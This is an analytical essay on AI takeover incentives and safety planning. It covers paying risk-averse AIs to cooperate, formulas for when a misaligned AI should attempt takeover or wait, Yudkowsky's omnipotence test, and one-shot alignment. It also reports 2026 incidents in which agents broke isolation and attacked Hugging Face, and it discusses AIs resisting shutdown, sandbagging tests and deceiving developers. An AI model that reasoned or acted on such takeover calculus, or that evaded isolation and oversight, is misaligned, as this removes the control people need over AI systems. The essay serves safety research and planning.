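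The exact degree of risk aversion does not matter much. If the AI were 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the example, the payment would rise from $394 to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a good price for superintelligent work. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394.

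### Whether training can make an AI risk-averse

Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic about training AIs to be risk-averse, because risk aversion is easy to reward correctly. It can be very hard to judge whether an AI has followed instructions across millions of lines of code, but a simple calculation shows which gamble a risk-averse agent should choose. The training target is also broad, since an AI could have the wrong final goal, such as making paperclips, and still be safe to deal with if it cared about money in the right way.

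Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four language models to behave as though the description were always in their instructions. The models had between 9 and 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models directly on sample gambles.

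The character training made the models substantially more risk-averse. When the researchers changed how they presented the gambles, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for the versions trained on sample gambles. With two Gemma models, though, training on sample gambles worked as well or better. In the Gemma models, risk aversion about money carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to saving lives and to another person's money. The larger Gemma model became too cautious about gambles close to the point of indifference. The training also unintentionally increased all four models' preference for immediate reward.

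These tests are very different from a real takeover, and nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world. Dhoot and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which risk aversion learned from small gambles partially carried over to gambles with astronomical stakes. (Thornley worked on both experiments.) But those questions were hypothetical, and a model that turns down a hypothetical gamble may behave differently when the gamble is real.

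Without such training, several companies' models seem to be becoming less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a smaller number for certain. On average, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, close to its average payoff of 10. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more so and often refused. The researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent. They also tested only even odds, so the results are limited evidence about how models treat small chances of an enormous gain.

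The proposal faces several objections, most of which *Risk-Averse AIs* discusses. An AI might use its pay to fund a rebellion, but Thornley and MacAskill reply that a few cents a day would add little to the power of AIs that companies already trust with important work. An outsider might offer the AI more money, but this kind of AI would care more about an offer's credibility than its size. The AI might also decide that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is foolish. The preference looks strange, but it is consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI with a series of bets that together guaranteed a loss.

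Risk aversion could be dangerous in an AI whose goal was to maximise human welfare. If sufficiently risk-averse, the AI might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny chance of a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining constant absolute risk aversion with that goal.

Deception is harder to answer, because an ambitious AI that understood its training could pretend to be risk-averse until it had a chance to take over. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion before an AI has the understanding and long-term goals it would need to deceive anyone, but they can only speculate about whether it would learn risk aversion first. An honest risk-averse AI might also distrust its employers, because companies control almost everything it sees, and developers and users often make it fake offers. Thornley and MacAskill suggest building a long public record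 of paying AIs as promised.

### Attempting now or waiting

An AI with poor odds today might do better to cooperate until it is stronger. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that waiting is also risky, because further training might change the AI's goal or its developers might replace it with a newer model.

Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in a year. If r is the chance that humans replace or alter it in the meantime, waiting pays when

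0.9 × (1 − r) > 0.6

so r must be less than one third. This assumes that the AI can try only once, and that replacement or alteration would be as bad for it as a failed takeover.

The AI gains less from waiting as its odds improve. If another year would raise its chance of success from 90% to 95%, it should wait only if r is below about 5%. If the year would raise its chance from 98% to 99%, it should wait only if r is below about 1%. An AI that faced even a small risk of replacement would therefore often act before it was nearly certain to win. The essay concludes that the first AI to attempt a takeover may be weaker than people expect, and that humans may find that AI easier to defeat.

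A change to the AI's goal might not be a total loss. If the original AI would value the altered AI's success half as much as its own, it should wait as long as r is below two thirds. The AI might also learn to manipulate its training so that its goal survived. If it learned this before it was strong enough to take over, training would give it no reason to hurry. According to the essay, an early AI probably couldn't do this reliably, but the question remains open.

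People also disagree about whether an early AI would calculate like this. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* thought that some AIs would attack too early and others would wait too long, because nothing in their training had taught them to reason well about their own future goals. Another expected that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational, but that less capable AIs might act recklessly before then. A third pointed out that an AI expecting to be replaced could publish arguments for its values, which might keep influencing people after it was deleted.

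The 60% and 90% in the example also depend on time favouring the AI. If humans were improving their defences, or a rival was about to appear, the AI's odds of success might fall while it waited.

### A model in which takeover always succeeds

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines an AI's choice between accepting the risk of shutdown and confronting humans. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period that it runs. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability s per period, after which it earns nothing. If it confronts them, it loses a one-time amount C and one period's reward, then runs for ever with no risk of shutdown. A reward one period later is worth γ times as much to the AI as the same reward now, where γ is the discount factor.

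The value of cooperating is

1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

and the value of confronting is

γ/(1 − γ) − C

If γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown, s, is 1% per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward and confronting is worth 99 − C. The AI should therefore confront humans if C is less than about 49 periods of reward. An AI that cares less about the future, with γ at 0.9, should confront them only if C is less than 4 periods of reward, even if its risk of shutdown is 10% per period.

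Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will usually confront humans if it looks far enough ahead, but the model assumes that every confrontation succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing and C is zero, an AI with γ = 0.99 has to weigh 99 times its chance of success against the value of cooperating.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
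|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

At a 1% risk of shutdown, an AI with a 40% chance of winning should cooperate, although under the original model it should fight. The table also shows that an AI has less to lose by rebelling if humans are likely to shut it down anyway. In practice, though, the vigilance that makes shutdown more likely would also make a takeover harder.

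Saklakov argues that an AI should confront humans either immediately or never, since waiting increases the risk of shutdown without improving its odds. This follows from assuming that success is certain and that the losses from confrontation never change. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI became more capable over time. An AI whose chance of success would rise from 60% to 90% could have a good reason to wait.

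The paper also argues that peace is unstable unless the AI would be worse off fighting, because otherwise humans who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first. This seems right within the model, but an AI could be worse off fighting even if it didn't share human values. A high chance of failure could be enough, as could a good wage or a low risk of shutdown. The model leaves out wages and gives the AI no value after a shutdown, so it can't be used to judge how much such measures would help.

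### Unsanctioned actions in 2026

AI agents have already broken rules without being nearly certain of getting away with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within days, and OpenAI later paused some of its training.

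In September, AISI reported on simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. The model may not have attempted an attack in every run, so this figure is not its success rate per attempt.

These cases show that an AI doesn't need near-certain success, or even a good chance of escaping notice, before it does something harmful that nobody asked for. They don't show that the agents weighed the attempt against their best alternative. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. An agent that cares only about its current test may have little to lose if humans discover a week later what it did.

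A superintelligence with long-term goals could lose far more than these agents by getting caught, and it would probably be better at predicting whether humans would notice. It might therefore avoid a risk that these agents took, or take the same risk and succeed. We can't tell from public reports which is more likely, because they cover only the actions that somebody noticed.

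## Whether safety plans should assume an omnipotent AI

AI safety planners can't know exactly how powerful a future AI will be, but they still have to decide how powerful an AI to plan for. An engineer may design a lift cable to hold ten times the weight of a full lift without expecting anyone to load it that heavily. Similarly, someone can reject the forecast that a superintelligence will be omnipotent and still want to build it so that it would be safe even if it were omnipotent.

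### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, proposes that designers imagine their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the AI would then do something catastrophic, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power. Yudkowsky thinks it is foolish to write a program that would hurt people if it could, and then rely on it being too weak to do so.

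He compares this to rocket software. Suppose NASA discovered that an alignment of four planets would make its code crash and a rocket's engines explode. The engineers would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because they would see that the program handled some general kind of situation wrongly.

An AI can pass the test without being able to use unlimited power well, as long as it notices that something strange has happened and suspends itself. Yudkowsky would rather have an AI detect its own new abilities and wait for approval before using them than have programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button. The pause button plan assumes that no gain will be too fast for a person to react to. He also prefers lists of permitted actions to lists of forbidden ones, because a more powerful AI will have options that nobody thought to forbid.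 If it sticks to a list of permitted actions, it won't take any of those options until people approve.

The test allows defences that depend on what an AI can't do. Even if an AI is designed not to want to contact the outside world without permission, its makers might still put its computers in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Yudkowsky calls this a secondary line of defence. He says designers should first assume that all such barriers will fail, and make the AI harmless anyway. Then they should assume that they have failed at this, and add barriers that would hold an AI with a realistic amount of power.

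Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares these barriers to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they don't plan to let the core melt down and rely on the shell to contain it.

Nobody yet knows how to build a powerful AI that passes the test. The same page explains the difficulty with an AI that wants to fetch coffee and has a shutdown button. The AI can't fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. If its designers make it want the button to exist, it will still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever humans want to press it, it will want humans not to want to press it. If they make it want to shut down after someone presses the button, it may first build another AI to fetch the coffee.

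### Systems with many parts

A commenter on Arbital asked how the test applies to an AI made of many interacting parts, or to a world with many AIs, and whether the whole system has to stay safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. The commenter thought this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and perhaps unnecessary, because the AIs that designed new AIs would probably notice any huge difference in power. One could reply that nobody should trust the difference to be small if a large enough one would cause a disaster, but the commenter did not find this compelling in cases where designers can say fairly precisely how small a difference is safe.

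Yudkowsky answered that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when part A gets too much smarter than part B. He said the system should detect that A is getting too far ahead, then limit A or suspend itself, and asked what would keep it safe otherwise. Another participant pointed out that the commenter had called the situation unlikely, not safe.

Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* gives an example of how such a difference could matter. One part of an AI suggests plans, and another checks them for problems. If the first part becomes much more powerful, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses, and the checker would then approve the plans it was supposed to stop.

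A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was less worried, because testing can often provide strong evidence. That is a fair point about parts that don't change after testing, but it is weaker for parts that keep learning. Yudkowsky's answer has a similar gap, because whatever measures the difference between A and B is also part of the system, and A might outgrow it too.

### One launch

Designers would have less need for such a strict test if they could always repair a dangerous AI after it went wrong. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in May 2026, Yudkowsky argues that they can't count on this, because once an AI can kill everyone, a bad enough mistake in aligning it with human goals leaves nobody to try again.

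He compares the problem to launching space probes, which engineers can't reach after launch. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers couldn't undo their mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

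NASA lost another probe, the $813 million Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics very well and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but those chambers couldn't reproduce eleven months without gravity. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position, because they understand the insides of their systems far less well than NASA understood space.

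He anticipates the reply that developers will get many attempts because they can experiment on weaker AIs. He answers that any experiment people are sure to survive involves an AI that can't kill them, and an AI that reasons well will know this. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, since a clever thief would return the ten dollars.

A project can also allow only one attempt even when many of its parts allow several. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed before the money runs out. In 1940 France could recover from losing a skirmish with Germany but not from losing the campaign. It had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, but left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its generals thought an army would need at least three days to get through. The German army got through quickly enough to win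 before France could adapt.

All of this requires only an AI that could defeat humanity if something went badly wrong, not an omnipotent one. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not consider any of the difficulties of alignment impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Having only one attempt doesn't mean a side will lose. Germany could not easily have repeated its 1940 attack through the Ardennes, but the gamble worked. An AI that tried to take over and failed might not get another chance either. The limit on attempts hurts whichever side understands the situation less well.

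### How much people can learn beforehand

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith points out that having only one chance isn't alarming in itself. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water gets no second chance if the water contains deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. For AI, this approach depends on whether weaker systems are similar enough to stronger ones to provide useful practice.

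In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, and that it would have little chance of staying in control if an incredibly powerful misaligned AI were already running somewhere. But he expects researchers to learn a lot before then through trial and error, for example by studying small-scale versions of alignment failures, including AIs that behave well in order to deceive their developers. He also expects AI to improve gradually, so that developers can keep training it as it becomes more intelligent, and weaker AIs can speed up alignment research before any AI can easily overpower humans.

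Christiano himself worries that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. An AI with the wrong goals might sell well for years, without the kind of collapse that forces engineers to change a bad bridge design.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the same case about recent models. It argues that the alignment methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to deal with the change from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then the change to the next model. A commenter agreed that this works for current models but doubted that it would keep working, because it relies on a more intelligent AI not doing anything drastic before humans have updated their defences.

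In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, several people thought that critics had misread Yudkowsky. They said he had never denied that people can learn from weaker AIs, only that they will learn enough. Sam Marks, one of those critics, replied that this doesn't settle the disagreement. He thinks there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that probability. In his view, the examples of space probes and forts don't show how large the reduction would be. This seems right, since they show that experience and testing can fall short, but not how often.

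Another commenter, from the AI Futures Project, proposed treating "first" as a matter of degree. Sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first attempt. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has reached space before is much more of one. AI also poses a testing problem that rockets don't. Engineers can test a spacecraft with a dummy of the right weight because it flies the same way whether or not the passenger is real, but an AI may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

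The same commenter guessed that developers would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through one critical attempt if they were no more overoptimistic than people usually are. For two independent attempts, the chance of getting through both would be (2/3)² ≈ 44%. The commenter expects more than one critical attempt, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. After also considering competition between companies and poor understanding of how AI works, the commenter put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep racing. These are intuitive guesses, but the reasoning behind them suggests that developers could use realistic tests to make a critical attempt less unfamiliar, and monitoring, backups and payments to AIs to make it less critical.

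Carlsmith goes further and asks whether a critical attempt has to happen at all. He describes four situations in which AIs could disempower humanity, some easier to prevent than others.

| What would be enough for a takeover | How humans might avoid the situation |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Spread power and defences widely enough that no single AI could win |
| Several AIs working together | Rely less on AIs to guard against other AIs, and limit their opportunities to coordinate |
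| Several AIs seeking power separately within a short time | Very difficult, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
| Several AIs seeking power separately over a long time | Notice and reverse each attempt before the next |

He thinks it is plausible that humans could avoid ever building an AI that could take over alone. But they might do so by using some superintelligent AIs to guard against others, and these AIs together might be able to take over. He also notes that there may be no definite moment when AI becomes powerful enough to take over. Each new AI might have a slightly better chance than the last, so developers might pass the first critical attempt without knowing it.

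### What goes wrong if planners assume too much power

A planner who expects an AI to be omnipotent will undervalue defences that could stop a weaker one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI will try to do something catastrophic, and monitoring would stop 60% of such attempts. Monitoring would then cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 8%. A planner certain that the AI could evade any monitoring would put the chance at 20% either way, and might not bother to monitor it. The same planner would see no point in paying AIs to cooperate, which can work only if an AI doubts that it would win.

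Yudkowsky's test avoids this mistake when people apply all of it, because it includes adding barriers even after designing the AI to be harmless. The test could still distort their priorities if they spent all their effort looking for a design that would be safe with unlimited power and never found one. Garrabrant becomes very worried about plans that depend on an AI staying weak, but accepts that people may have to use such systems and be careful not to push them too far.

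Imagining an omniscient AI also makes it easy to overlook accidents. Suppose an AI wants to help people, and would do so if it knew everything. It passes the omnipotence test, but because its knowledge is actually limited, it might misjudge the side effects of a drug and kill thousands of people.

Garrabrant gives an example of a design that is safe only if the AI is capable enough. The AI predicts what humans would approve of, and does only that. With perfect predictions, it would never do anything they would reject, but if its predictions were poor and it combined many of them, the errors could multiply until it effectively pursued a random goal.

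Even people who work on AI safety can miss this danger. In *Robustness to Scaling Down*, a researcher at the AI company Conjecture admits to having seen the value of this kind of check only recently. The commenter on *Robustness to Scale* saw no strong reason for concern if tests show that the relevant part of an AI is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. Such a result would be reassuring about the AI that predicts human approval, as long as the tests included situations as unfamiliar as those it would face in use.

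Ordinary software faults can cause accidents too. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* mentions rounding errors and memory leaks, which a sufficiently advanced AI would fix in itself but a less advanced one might not. If such a fault changed the AI's goals early on, the AI might later become able to repair itself but see no reason to restore its original goals.

Greater intelligence should prevent many accidents, but a superintelligence could still fail at tasks inside its "incompetence gap", and its mistakes could do more damage than a person's. If it made one major decision a day, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years would be 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%.

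The engineers who lost Viking 1 were trying to keep it working. A loyal AI could similarly break the software that lets humans correct it while trying to improve that software. Its makers could reduce this risk by having it test changes on a copy, keep the old version, and wait for an independent check before doing anything irreversible. They might overlook these precautions if they worried only about an AI that never makes mistakes.

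### What goes wrong if planners assume too little

A safety plan that assumes an AI can't do something may fail if the assumption is wrong. Carlsmith points out that relying on such an assumption is itself a critical attempt, even if nobody has to rely on the AI's goals.

An assumption that the AI's abilities are limited may be wrong from the start because testers didn't bring out its full abilities. For example, Stockfish's losses when playing without its queen understated what a chess program trained for that handicap could do. An AI might also do badly on a test on purpose if it knew that a good result would lead to tighter restrictions.

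Even a correct estimate of AI capabilities can go out of date. METR's doubling time of 131 days implies that the tasks AI systems can complete get about 2.6 times as long in six months. Task length isn't a direct measure of danger, but a company that based its safeguards on one model could badly misjudge a model released six months later.

Planners may also fail to imagine how an AI could get around a barrier. *Non-adversarial principle* gives the example of an AI on a computer with no network connection that sends mobile phone signals by varying how it uses the computer's memory. In a more ordinary case, the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack found a way to exchange messages. Anyone applying the omnipotence test would have asked beforehand what the agents would do if the isolation failed.

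### Safeguards tied to measured capabilities

In 2026, AI developers commonly measure what a model can do and add safeguards when it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. If a model can't plan a serious cyberattack, for example, they may see little need to guard against that. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith expected many of the most relevant safety cases to depend heavily on claims that a model can't do something dangerous, especially in the near term.

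A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives Anthropic's approach as an example. According to the commenter, the company's methods for finding out whether a model is misaligned depend substantially on showing that the model lacks the abilities it would need to hide misalignment. These tests become less reliable as models get closer to having those abilities. The commenter thinks Anthropic's own reports, which include system cards on the testing of its models and updates on alignment risk, show that confidence in the models' alignment should be falling. The essay's author had not read the reports but replied that this seemed very possible.

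Safeguards based on capability let people use weaker AIs and learn from them, as Christiano hopes. They also depend on something developers can test today, whereas nobody can test how an omnipotent AI would behave.

Testers can still ask a limited version of Yudkowsky's question by removing one barrier at a time, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra without its hacking safeguards. A developer who ties safeguards to capability would treat the model's unrequested attacks as a reason to keep the safeguards on and strengthen them. Under the omnipotence test, the attacks show a flaw in the model that stronger safeguards would hide but not fix.

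If developers used only AIs that they could show passed the omnipotence test, they could not build a superintelligence with present methods. Yudkowsky accepts this. In *Irretrievability* he compares building one to releasing a contagious virus that is supposed to make everyone immortal, which a competent engineer would refuse to attempt. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, is more optimistic that AIs smarter than humans might turn down opportunities to seize power even if their motives were strange to us. But he thinks relying on this would be extremely dangerous.

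Developers who go ahead anyway need to leave themselves time to respond. Suppose a company needs five months to test its models and install new safeguards, and the relevant ability doubles every 131 days. The ability would grow about 2.2-fold in those five months, so the company would have to start work when its models had reached about 45% of the dangerous level, or earlier if its tests might have underestimated the models' ability.
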